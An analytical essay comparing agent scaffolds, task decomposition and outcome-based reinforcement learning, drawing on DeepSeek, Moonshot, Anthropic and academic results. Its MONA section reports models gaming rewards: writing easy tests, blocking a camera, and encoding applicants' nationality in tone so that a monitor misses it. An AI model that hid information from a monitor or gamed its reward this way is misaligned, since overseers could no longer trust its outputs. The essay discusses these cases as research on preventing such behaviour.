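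The repeated-runs model does not explain the best agent, which solved 147 issues. The other four solved between 102 and 119 each, and if luck were the only difference, the best of five would solve about 125. The best agent's scaffold was therefore probably better than the others, but prompts, workflows and tools all differed, and the totals don't show which of them mattered. To get all 184 fixes, a user would also need to pick the right patch from five candidates, which the benchmark does with tests that the user may not have.

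Most of the improvements that Hao and colleagues found with their own system are ordinary. In their system, an optimiser reads the records of an agent's attempts and edits its prompts, tools and stored advice. In one case, agents were saving their changes in a way that left the final submission empty. Adding a check before submission raised the success rate by more than two percentage points without splitting the problem into parts.

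### Whether scaffolds matter less as models improve

If stronger models gain less from elaborate scaffolds, Habryka's forecast of heavily trained agents in simple scaffolds is more likely to come true, regardless of what worked in 2023.

*Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (Li, Li et al., 2026) provides some of the best evidence that weak models gain most from a better scaffold. The researchers started with a scaffold that gave access to a model and tools but contained no strategy, and another language model improved it after each batch of failures. Routine decisions, such as when to refine a search or stop, gradually moved into code, while the original model continued to interpret text. On WebArena-Verified, a benchmark of website tasks, the finished scaffolds solved about 45% of tasks with each of three models, which ranged from 4 billion to 120 billion parameters. The smallest model had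 solved only 6.7% in an ordinary tool-calling loop, so it gained about 38 points. The method also reduced model calls by at least 76%.

Getting the same result from a model thirty times smaller is useful for anyone who wants to run an agent on a phone, but it also means the largest model's extra ability went unused. If a future model could solve 60% of these tasks in a plain loop, putting it in a scaffold that always scores 45% would make it worse. Sutton described this pattern. Developers could build a new scaffold for each generation, but it would only help with things the new model still did badly.

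In *ReCreate*, GPT-5 mini did the tasks while Claude Opus 4.5 revised the scaffolds. The average score over 13 benchmarks was 66.2%, compared with 59.3% for simple chain-of-thought prompting. When GPT-5 mini also did the revising, in most areas the resulting scaffolds did not beat ones designed by people. Part of the gain thus seems to come from the stronger model's knowledge, which reaches the weaker one as written advice, and the strongest available model can't gain in this way because there is no stronger model to advise it.

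Two other comparisons point in the same direction. The Google study found that adding agents brought little or no benefit once a single agent solved more than about 45% of a task set. In early 2026, the evaluation group METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Neither model did significantly better there than in METR's own, more general scaffolds.

This trend has exceptions. One of the strongest models in the world gained 37 points on ARC-AGI-3 from better context management, and Zhang and colleagues' results with GPT-5 are another exception. A better model needs fewer reminders about how to do a task, but it also attempts longer tasks, whose history can become too long for the model to use well. The benefit of detailed instructions and fixed steps therefore seems likely to shrink faster than the benefit of managing context. A falling gain on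 any one benchmark is limited evidence for the trend, because a model that already scores 90% can gain at most ten points.

### Judging the 50% forecast

Christiano's 50% forecast sets a high standard because it compares the gain from hiding context with the gain from chain of thought. In 2022, chain of thought raised the score of Google's large PaLM model from about 18% to 57% on school math problems, and anyone could get this gain by changing the prompt.

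Hiding context has produced no gains comparable to those from chain of thought on problems that fit comfortably into one context. Anthropic's factored decomposition was slightly less accurate than chain of thought. Kumar and colleagues' workflows beat tuned prompts by at most eight points, even with tools, and a single call beat the workflow by 30 points on the penguin questions. The Google study found a large gain on financial analysis but also large losses on planning. The method has to suit the task closely, so it doesn't obviously improve performance the way chain of thought did.

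The forecast does better on tasks that strain a single context. MAKER's gain is far larger than any from chain of thought, though on a puzzle suited to MAKER, and *Recursive Language Models* reports useful gains on practical tasks. Its 13% gain over Claude Code is still well short of PaLM's threefold improvement, and some of it comes from managing context. The successes are mostly on tasks where context length is a serious limitation, the one case Christiano singled out.

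On this evidence, the forecast has not come true in general, but Habryka's doubt that decomposition with hidden context ever helps on realistic tasks was too strong. Most of these experiments used models with little or no practice in writing assignments for copies of themselves, so the results may understate what models trained to delegate can do.

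## Experiments that change what training rewards

Training experiments can change the weights, which scaffold experiments keep fixed, while leaving the scaffold the same. They can therefore test Christiano's guess that end-to-end training would add only a little to what agents can do.

### From a batch of attempts to new weights

Outcome-based training needs a cheap way to score huge numbers of results, so most of it uses problems that a program can check. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It repeats five steps:

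1. The model attempts one problem several times. It picks tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A program scores each attempt, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The algorithm compares each score with the group's average.
4. It adjusts the weights so that tokens in above-average attempts become more likely and tokens in below-average attempts become less likely.
5. The adjusted model makes the next batch of attempts.

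For a group of G attempts with scores R₁ to R_G, the group-relative advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

where std is the standard deviation. This single number scales the update for every token in the attempt.

Suppose a model tries a problem four times and only the first attempt is right. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. The right attempt gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. If three attempts had been right, each would have got 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. The rarer result always gets the advantage with the larger absolute value.

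If all four attempts score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts will fail all four about 96% of the time. With 16 attempts, it will still fail all of them about 85% of the time.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm from 2017, uses a second network's estimate of the expected score where GRPO uses the group average. Both limit how far one batch can move the model. If rₜ is a token's new probability divided by its old one, they maximise the average over tokens of

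min( rₜAₜ, clip(rₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aₜ )

where clip keeps rₜ within the two bounds. With ε = 0.2, a token in a successful attempt earns nothing more once its probability has risen from 10% to 12%. The choice of algorithm seems to matter little. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, re-implemented six of them and found only slight differences in the results.

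### Steps against answers, before 2025

In 2022, before anyone trained agents this way, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained models on school math problems with feedback on either the final answer or each step. Both kinds of feedback produced about the same share of wrong answers, but a model trained on answers alone more often reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. To fix that, the team needed human judgements of the steps or a reward model that imitated them. In their best system, 3.4% of right answers came from faulty reasoning, down from the previous best of 14.0%.

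In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected 800,000 human judgements of individual steps in solutions to competition problems. They trained one reward model on these judgements and another on final answers, then had each pick the best of up to 1,860 attempts at a problem. The step-trained model picked a correct answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the answer-trained model and 69.6% for a majority vote. This was good evidence that step judgements help select solutions. But the team didn't use either reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the experiment didn't show which reward trains a better problem solver.

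### Why DeepSeek rewarded only answers

DeepSeek's R1-Zero, from January 2025, is the best-known test of outcome rewards alone. DeepSeek started from a pretrained model and skipped the usual stage of imitating worked examples. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, the rewards came from fixed rules that checked the answer and the format. DeepSeek reported that single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a math competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

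*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that the model also came to write longer responses during training and to reconsider what it had already written, often after a word such as "wait". Training did not directly reward either behavior, but both became more common because attempts that showed them scored better.

DeepSeek tried rewarding intermediate steps but abandoned the approach. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study of how research ideas develop, summarizes the reasons given in DeepSeek's report. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and to judge whether it is correct. If a model judges the steps, the model being trained learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, and developers have to keep retraining the judge. DeepSeek avoided learned judges of final answers at this stage for the same reason.

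These reasons deserve some weight because they come from a developer that wanted the method to work. But they are a brief account of an early failure, without a controlled comparison. DeepSeek was also working on problems with checkable answers, where it could easily reward correct answers instead. Ought's case for rewarding process was strongest for questions whose outcomes nobody can score in time, and R1-Zero provides no evidence about those.

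The released model, R1, is weaker evidence for pure outcome training than R1-Zero. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek first trained R1 on thousands of conversational examples (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Later stages added about 800,000 selected samples and, for general tasks, reward models that predict what people prefer. A reward for keeping to one language slightly lowered performance.

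### Agents trained on whole tasks

R1-Zero answered questions without using tools. When an agent uses tools, its attempt also contains text it didn't write, such as search results, and a single score may have to cover dozens of actions.

Search-R1, a 2025 academic project, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write search queries while reasoning. It rewarded the model only for matching the known answer and excluded the text returned by the search engine from the training update. On seven sets of factual questions, the trained model averaged about 43%. A fixed pipeline that retrieved passages once and then answered scored about 30%, and a search agent that relied on prompting alone scored about 21%. Reinforcement learning without search reached about 28%, so neither search nor reinforcement learning alone explains the result.

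The Chinese company Moonshot AI applied the idea to longer research tasks with Kimi-Researcher, an agent it announced in June 2025. The agent had a search tool, a text browser and a code interpreter, and Moonshot rewarded it for correct final answers. It averaged 23 reasoning steps and more than 200 web pages per task. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, its score rose from 8.6% to 26.9%. Moonshot attributed almost all of the gain to end-to-end reinforcement learning, but published too little detail for outsiders to check this.

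Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026) give the clearest account of such training in *Endless Terminals*. They trained small models to work in the command line. A language model wrote the tasks, such as finding errors in log files or repairing a configuration, along with tests for success. OpenAI's o3 then tried each task 16 times, and the researchers kept the 3,255 tasks that it solved at least once. The scaffold is minimal. The model writes some reasoning and a command, reads the output and continues, with its whole history in view. The reward is 1 if the final tests pass and 0 otherwise.

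| Model | New tasks of the same kind, before | After | TerminalBench 2.0, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0% | 18.2% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7% | 53.3% | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, after imitating a stronger model's work | 42.6% | 59.0% | 1.1% | 6.7% |

On tasks like those in training, Qwen2.5-7B's success rate rose about fivefold. On TerminalBench 2.0, a harder set of 89 human-written tasks, the same model solved about one more task, and the best model about five more. On a third set, which included general software engineering, the best model improved only from 9.7% to 10.2%. Gandhi and colleagues point out that their models beat versions of the same models with more elaborate scaffolds on TerminalBench. That agrees with Habryka's forecast, but at scores this low the lead is a handful of tasks.

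The best model got stuck repeating the same commands in 39% of the tasks it never solved. After a first error, 49% of the commands in successful runs were distinct, compared with 18% in the runs that looped. The agents had at most 16 turns in training and 64 in the test, so they had little practice recovering from a long series of mistakes.

This kind of training has become cheap. Training each of the two smaller models took four processors about two days, or 192 processor-hours, which would cost around $400 at $2 per processor-hour. By the earlier price comparison, a scaffold that needs 20 runs per task at $1 each would stay cheaper for only the first 21 tasks. This estimate excludes the cost of making the tasks. The filter discarded about half of the candidates, so o3 must have made roughly 100,000 attempts. The filter also removed every task that o3 could not solve.

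### Pipelines as practice for agents

Fixed pipelines got their best result against agents in software engineering. Agentless, from 2024, sends each bug report through the same stages. The model finds the relevant files and lines, writes several candidate patches and tests them, but never chooses what to do next. With GPT-4o, it fixed 32% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite, more than any open-source agent at the time, at about $0.70 per issue. Those agents used models with little or no training in long tool use, and an agent without that training has many chances to go wrong.

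Kimi-Dev, a 72-billion-parameter model that Moonshot released in 2025, combined the two approaches. Its developers trained it on the separate stages of a pipeline for fixing software issues, especially writing patches and writing tests, and used reinforcement learning to reward patches that passed tests. In the pipeline, it solved 60.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-screened issues, by writing many patches and tests for each issue and using them to choose one patch.

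The developers then trained the model on about 5,000 recorded agent runs. As a free-running agent, it solved 48.6% of issues with a single attempt at each. The pipeline scored almost 12 points higher, but it had many more attempts per issue, so the gap is poor evidence of which structure is better.

The pipeline in Kimi-Dev worked as a training exercise. It taught skills that an agent also needs, such as finding the right file and writing a useful test. A weak model can also earn frequent rewards on checkable stages, whereas it would earn almost none on whole tasks. Training a model this way resembles amplification and distillation. If it becomes standard, engineers will keep designing decompositions for training, even if no finished agent runs inside one.

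### New strategies or more reliable old ones

In the comments on *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* in 2023, Christiano argued that models could use chain of thought almost entirely because they had copied human reasoning. He contrasted this with reinforcement learning that teaches models new cognitive strategies. Two years later, researchers were arguing about whether large-scale reinforcement learning had taught models any such strategies.

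Yue and colleagues tested this by giving models many attempts. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that it solves with probability p each time, the expected value is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With one attempt per problem, trained models beat the base models they came from. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On one set of science and math problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

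The curves can cross like this because training makes the model more reliable on some problems but less able to solve others. For example, a base model might solve each problem in a set on 5% of its attempts, while a trained version solves 80% of the problems on half of its attempts and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the base model would score 5% and the trained one 40%. With 256 attempts, the base model would score almost 100% and the trained one 80%.

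A model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer by luck, so the researchers read some of the solutions. They checked 25 of the hardest school math problems that the base model solved, and 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. On AIME, the problems that the trained model could solve were nearly a subset of those that the base model could. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions. By contrast, a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning beat its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues concluded that current outcome training makes models more efficient at finding solutions the base model can already produce, but doesn't create new ones.

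*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) proposes a mechanism for the narrowing. Training on one problem changes weights that the model also uses for other problems, which can make it worse at them. If the model rarely solves a problem, training has few successes to reinforce and doesn't repair the damage.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, agree that pass@256 falls but interpret the fall differently. If a model solves a problem in one of eight training attempts, and that is its true success rate, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts is already 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, or almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it can make the model's solutions more alike and lower pass@256 on other problems. In their experiment, continuing training from the fifth to the twentieth pass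 through the data raised one-attempt accuracy on two hard benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. An overall decline in pass@256 could therefore hide some real gains.

They looked for such gains among problems that the base model had failed 256 times, and some did become solvable during training. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times, and then a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256 without any training. Their other experiment provides stronger evidence. They updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. The model could still learn from these problems because each wrong answer scored −1, which made it less likely. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's on hard benchmarks.

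Tasks that the base model never solves give the strongest replies. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model had to write programs for an unfamiliar puzzle game. Before training, it solved none of the problems in 128 attempts each. After training in stages, it solved all 100 test problems, an improvement that chance can't plausibly explain. The early stage gave partial credit for each test that a program passed, so failed attempts could earn different rewards. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a model that reads images never solved mazes of five or more steps with at least two turns, even in 512 attempts. After training, it solved about 10% of mazes with two turns.

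*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 across several model families. But a teacher guides the model on problems at or beyond the limit of its ability, so some of the new reasoning comes from the teacher. Yue and colleagues had already found that imitating a stronger model extends the range of problems a weaker model can solve.

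A more recent idea is that reinforcement learning makes new wholes out of old parts. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, trained models to apply chains of text transformations and tested them on combinations absent from training. Their theory explains how reward can isolate a useful step. If a share q of attempts contains the step, and attempts succeed at rate s₁ with it and s₀ without it, its share among successful attempts is

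q·s₁ / (q·s₁ + (1 − q)·s₀)

For example, suppose a step occurs in 10% of attempts, and attempts succeed 50% of the time with it and 10% of the time without it. The step then occurs in about 36% of successful attempts, so training on those attempts makes it more common. If the step never occurs, this training can't introduce it, as the sceptics argue.

Kong and colleagues found that models did best when imitation had covered all the basic operations and reinforcement learning concentrated on new combinations of them. Practice on whole chains of operations also generalised better than practice on single operations. If an operation was missing from the reinforcement learning, practising it alone afterwards didn't fix this, but practising chains that contained it did. In this artificial setting, a model can't learn to combine parts by practising each one separately. Kimi-Dev is consistent with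 this, since its developers added recordings of complete agent runs after training on separate stages.

I expect most ordinary training to work as Yue and colleagues describe, except where partial credit or carefully chosen problems help the model learn tasks at which it initially had no success.

Greater reliability can help an agent a great deal, even if it learns nothing new. Suppose a task needs five correct moves in a row and a base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It completes the task once in 100,000 attempts on average, so its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts is about 0.3%. If training raises its accuracy on each move to 90%, a single attempt succeeds 59% of the time. Yue and colleagues tested mostly single answers, and they named training on many-turn tasks as one way reinforcement learning might still produce new abilities.

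### Rewarding only what an overseer can foresee

Christiano wanted to train on an overseer's judgement of each step. The main test of this for agents comes from Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper with Rohin Shah as senior author. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the action at step i to maximise

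rᵢ + Σ γ^(j−i) · rⱼ, summed over all later steps j

where r is the reward at each step and γ discounts later rewards. MONA trains it to maximise

rᵢ + approvalᵢ

where the approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be. The agent can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps look promising to the overseer in advance. A later payoff never flows back to the action that set it up.

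In one experiment, a model from Google's Gemini family wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A judge scored whether each test was correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem. Suppose easy and thorough tests both earn 0.9, and the code then earns 1.0 on easy tests and 0.5 on thorough ones. Ordinary training compares the totals, 1.9 and 1.4, so it favors easy tests. MONA compares only the scores for the tests, which are both 0.9, so it favors neither. In the actual experiment, ordinary training earned more reward than MONA but produced worse code, as measured by hidden tests.

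In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor didn't detect it. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the decisions changed. The model trained with MONA didn't do this, and scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

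Stopping later rewards from influencing earlier steps prevented the cheating. Step-level rewards alone didn't, since both methods received identical rewards at every step. The source of the approval also matters. When Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen copy of the model finish the task and used its score as the approval, the hidden signals returned. The automatic step rewards that Jia and colleagues analysed depend on outcomes in the same way.

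The loss in performance is harder to establish. In these experiments, agents trained with MONA lost only reward they should not have earned, because the researchers had designed tasks that rewarded cheating. Where the reward is accurate, MONA could make an agent perform worse. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant, and an overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues expect some loss of this kind and don't recommend MONA for current systems. The two language-model tasks also had only two steps each, so they don't show whether the method could train a competitive agent for work that takes hundreds of steps.

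*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced perfect approval with a learned judge in MONA's third task, a small grid game where an agent can block a camera and score twice. In the original team's data, ordinary training led to cheating 91.5% of the time, while MONA with perfect approval led to the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. Heath's best learned judge produced no cheating but only 11.9% intended behaviour. That run had only 1,536 training steps, against about a million in the original, so the agent had barely learned the game, and we can't use the gap to measure how much an imperfect overseer reduces intended behaviour.

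In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano predicted that agents built from readable steps might reach human-level usefulness before reward hacking became serious. The loan experiment suggests that this prediction depends heavily on that condition, because a fairly weak model learned to hide information in readable prose once its training rewarded the result.

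### Was the gain marginal?

Christiano's guess was wrong for the tasks that developers train for. Qwen2.5-7B gained 43 points on new terminal tasks in an unchanged agent loop, Moonshot reported that Kimi-Researcher tripled its score, and R1-Zero gained 55 points on AIME without tools. Christiano also guessed that the effect would be smaller than that of RLHF. On the exams in OpenAI's 2023 report, GPT-4 averaged 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after it. RLHF improved usefulness far more, since people preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with it to the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. But the exam scores are the closer comparison, because Christiano was talking about how well agents perform tasks.

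A defender of the guess could reply that a scaffold might have extracted the same ability. Yue and colleagues found that base models with 256 attempts beat trained models with one attempt by more than 40 points. If a program can recognise a right answer, a scaffold that keeps trying can outperform a trained model that tries once, at a much higher cost per task. This works for code with good tests, but not for the ministry's estimate of the drinks tax, where nobody can tell which of 256 answers is right, or for long tasks where all 256 attempts fail.

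The small gains outside the training tasks are a better defence. A model that improves fivefold on invented terminal tasks but solves only one more task on TerminalBench has mostly learned to do the invented tasks. Frontier developers train on far more varied tasks, so their gains may spread further, but they rarely publish results for the same model in the same scaffold with and without the training. R1-Zero also makes it harder to judge which of the two men was right, because its gain came with longer written reasoning.

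## Deployed agents and models trained to delegate

Published training experiments rarely use frontier models, so much of the evidence about what works at full scale comes from commercial agents. OpenAI's Deep research agent, released in February 2025, is close to what Habryka had expected, a heavily trained model in a simple scaffold. In June 2025, Anthropic described a research product in which one agent writes assignments for others, which is closer to Christiano's picture.

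### One research agent trained on whole tasks

OpenAI's deep research agent takes a user's question, browses the web on its own and returns a report with citations. According to *Introducing deep research*, it learned to plan and carry out long searches through end-to-end reinforcement learning on hard browsing and reasoning tasks. The *Deep research system card* (2025) adds that OpenAI made new browsing datasets for this training, from which the model learned to search, click, scroll, read files and run Python code for calculations and graphs. A human researcher would use largely the same tools.

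Some of the training tasks had known answers, while others were open-ended and came with a rubric listing what a good response should contain. According to the web version of OpenAI's *Deep research* system card, a model that reasons in writing graded each response.

Rubrics weaken Ought's argument about missing outcomes. Nobody can quickly find out how far drink sales would fall under a national tax, but an expert can write a rubric that gives a report credit for estimating how much of the tax shops pass on to customers and for warning about cross-border shopping. Developers can then reward finished reports even when nobody knows the true answer. However, training can exploit the grading model's mistakes, which is why DeepSeek avoided learned judges for R1-Zero. Moonshot AI has since accepted this risk on a large scale with its Kimi K2.5 model. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes model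 graders for chat, coding and search agents, with several alternative rubrics to make any one grader harder to exploit.

In Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, Isa Fulford and Josh Tobin, who led the deep research product, said that reinforcement learning on top of existing models will probably be a critical part of how people build the most powerful agents. They had launched a product trained this way three weeks earlier, and their opinion doesn't replace a comparison with other designs.

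OpenAI says users get citations and a summary of the agent's thinking, so an official at the ministry could check whether a cited study contains the figure attributed to it. But a summary can't show whether the estimate came from the cited studies.

A single agent on a long task eventually fills its context. *Recursive Language Models* dealt with this by splitting up the input, but developers can also train the agent to manage its own memory. In *SFR-DeepResearch* (2025), a research agent gets an alert when its memory has grown too long and uses a clean-up tool to keep only what seems important. Because this happens during reinforcement learning, the agent can learn from final results what it should have kept. If the method works well enough, it removes the main practical reason for hiding context.

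### A lead agent and its subagents

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that makes a plan and saves it outside its context, which the system cuts off at 200,000 tokens. The lead then creates subagents, usually three to five at once. Each receives a written assignment, searches in its own context and returns its findings. If something is missing, the lead can create more subagents. At the end, another agent matches the report's claims to their sources.

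This system outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test of research questions. The lead agent and the single agent were both Claude Opus 4, and the subagents were the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4. The figure is presumably a relative gain, which would mean the single agent scored at most about 53%, since 1.902 times its score can't exceed 100%. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index. The single agent searched for them one after another and failed, while the lead agent divided up the work and found them. This task is about as easy to divide as any, because each company's board can be looked up separately.

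The two systems did not use equal computation. Anthropic says that its agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as an ordinary agent. In its analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens to solve the problem. The gain is therefore poor evidence that hiding context improves reasoning. It better supports the exception Christiano made in 2023, that several contexts let a system use computation that one context has no room for.

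Replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 helped more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did.

People wrote most of the rules for delegating. Early versions created 50 subagents for simple questions. When the lead agent gave short assignments such as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent investigated the 2021 shortage of chips for cars, while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. Ought's volunteers had repeated each other's work in much the same way. Anthropic's engineers changed the prompts so that every assignment states an objective, an output format, suitable sources and tools, and where the subtask ends. They also added guidelines for how much effort to spend, from one agent making three to ten tool calls for a simple fact to more than ten subagents for complex research.

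Anthropic can train frontier models, yet it described prompting as its main way of improving how these agents work together. This counts against Habryka's suggestion that people build scaffolds because they can't train such models. But prompts are much quicker to change than weights, so Anthropic may have relied on prompting only because it suited a new product.

The system still has trouble whenever a subagent learns something that matters to the others. The subagents can't talk to each other, and the lead agent can't redirect them while it waits for the whole group to finish. Anthropic considers the design a poor fit for tasks in which every agent needs the same context or the parts depend heavily on each other, which it says includes most programming.

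Readable steps helped Anthropic's engineers find faults. Users complained that the agents missed obvious information, and the team couldn't tell whether the cause was a bad query, a poor source or a broken tool until it recorded the full course of each run. The engineers still evaluated the agents mainly by results rather than step by step, because two good runs might take entirely different routes. A model graded the finished reports for accuracy, citations, completeness, sources and efficient use of tools.

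### The case for keeping one agent

Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, published the best-known argument against such designs in June 2025, under the title *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Every action involves decisions that nobody writes down.
2. Agents that can't see each other's actions will make some of these decisions differently.
3. Their work will therefore conflict, and the agent that combines it can't easily repair the conflict.

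Cognition gives the example of agents building a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird. One subagent builds a background that looks like Super Mario, another builds a bird that doesn't move like the one in the original, and a third agent has to combine them into a game. Longer instructions would help, but whoever writes them has to foresee each misunderstanding. Cognition recommended a single agent with one continuous history, and a separate model to compress that history when it gets too long.

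The argument is much stronger for writing than for reading. Two subagents that read different studies of drinks taxes may duplicate work or miss something, but neither changes anything the other relies on. When subagents edit the same program, however, they can each make reasonable choices that together break it. Anthropic and Cognition therefore disagreed less than their titles suggest, since both thought programming was poorly suited to being divided among several agents at once. The results of the Google study of agent groups also fit this pattern, with a large gain on financial analysis and losses on crafting.

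In December 2024, Anthropic distinguished workflows, whose steps follow code written in advance, from agents, which direct their own steps. It advised developers to start with the simplest design that works and add complexity only when it improves results. The distinction doesn't depend on how much context each model call receives, since a workflow can pass the whole problem to every call and an agent can give a subagent a single sentence.

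Views on multi-agent designs were changing quickly. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, a short post about the research system, wrote that he had doubted such designs because one careful prompt to a frontier model was usually enough, but that Anthropic's description of the system had changed his mind.

### Coding agents in a simple loop

Most coding agents of 2025 and 2026 use a simple loop. The model reads files, runs commands, looks at the output, edits the code and runs the tests until it decides it has finished. Developers don't prescribe stages such as "find the fault" or "write three candidate patches". The model learned in training when to do these things.

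Kimi K2.5 shows how little scaffolding such a model needs. Moonshot tested it on software issues with a command line, four tools for creating, viewing and editing files, one tool for submitting the result, and prompts suited to the task. It solved 76.8% of SWE-bench Verified, averaged over five runs. Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi-Dev, had reached 60.4% in a designed pipeline. K2.5 is far larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. But in this case a later model in a simple loop did better than an earlier one in a designed pipeline, as we would expect from Sutton's argument.

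K2.5 got its best scores on these coding tests with its thinking mode off, that is, without an extended chain of thought. This supports Habryka's forecast that internal computation would replace written reasoning less than it seems to, because a coding agent still writes commands and edits and reads the results as text. It can learn from a failed test something that it would otherwise have had to work out. In a long programming task, much of the serial computation takes place in these readable exchanges, so turning off the chain of thought doesn't reduce the model to a single forward pass.

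Agents in these loops call subagents as they would any other tool. Willison noted that people who had reverse-engineered Claude Code found that it could delegate some code research to a subagent through a tool call. This use is sensible by Cognition's own argument, since the subagent reads and reports while one agent makes the changes. The main agent gets an answer without filling its context with every file the subagent opened.

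Developers have since divided up much larger programming jobs. In July 2026, one engineer supervised about 50 parallel workflows to port Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to the programming language Rust. A port is unusually easy to split because the existing program already defines what each part should do. A worker translating one part therefore has far fewer unspecified details to decide than someone designing a new game. Developers can also test the new version's behaviour against the old.

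The Bun port also shows how little of these systems' output a person may be able to read. An engineer who divides an hour equally among 50 workflows has 72 seconds for each, and so has to rely mostly on tests and other automatic checks, even if every line is clear. This is a practical example of Gwern's argument from Amdahl's law, and it applies to decomposed systems as much as to single agents.

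### Training a model to delegate

Developers can also combine the two approaches by using reinforcement learning to teach a model how to divide work. Neither Christiano nor Habryka clearly described this combination in 2023.

Kimi K2.5's "agent swarm" is the best-documented large example of a trained orchestrator. It can use up to 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls on a single task. Training updates only the orchestrator, while the subagents are frozen copies of earlier versions of the model. Their reports are treated like search results during training.

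Kimi Team froze the subagents because a single final score gives little information about which agents deserve credit. If every agent learned from that score, training would reinforce a subagent's mistakes when the swarm got the right answer and discourage its good work when the swarm got the wrong one. Training would also be unstable, because the orchestrator would have to adapt to subagents that kept changing. For efficiency, the team started with small subagents and moved to larger ones later.

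The reward for an attempt is

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

where r_perf scores the final result, r_parallel rewards creating subagents, and r_finish rewards the share of assigned subtasks that the subagents complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training.

Suppose an untrained orchestrator succeeds on 40% of tasks when it works alone and on 30% when it delegates, because its assignments are still poor. With r_perf alone, training would teach it to stop delegating before it had learned to do it well. Kimi Team calls this serial collapse. A bonus of 0.2 for creating subagents raises the average reward for delegating to 0.5, so the orchestrator keeps practising. But it can also get the bonus by creating subagents with nothing useful to do, which is why the reward includes r_finish. Once both bonuses are removed, delegating increases the reward only if it improves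 results.

The time limit provides another incentive. Training counts *critical steps*, which means that when several subagents work at once, only the longest run counts:

critical steps = Σₜ ( S_main(t) + maxᵢ S_sub,i(t) )

Here S_main(t) is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage t, and S_sub,i(t) is the number subagent i takes. If the orchestrator takes one step and three subagents take 10, 12 and 30, the stage counts as 31 critical steps, although the system has taken 53 steps in total. Splitting the longest job into two of 15 steps reduces the count to 16. Adding 20 subagents with short, pointless jobs doesn't increase it, so the measure limits waiting time but not the amount of computation.

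The training tasks were also hard for a single agent to finish within its limits, such as searching many independent sources or downloading large numbers of files. Accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose during training, so reinforcement learning can teach a model to delegate when the tasks and limits favour it. The result leaves open whether a model would discover delegation by itself, and serial collapse suggests that it might not.

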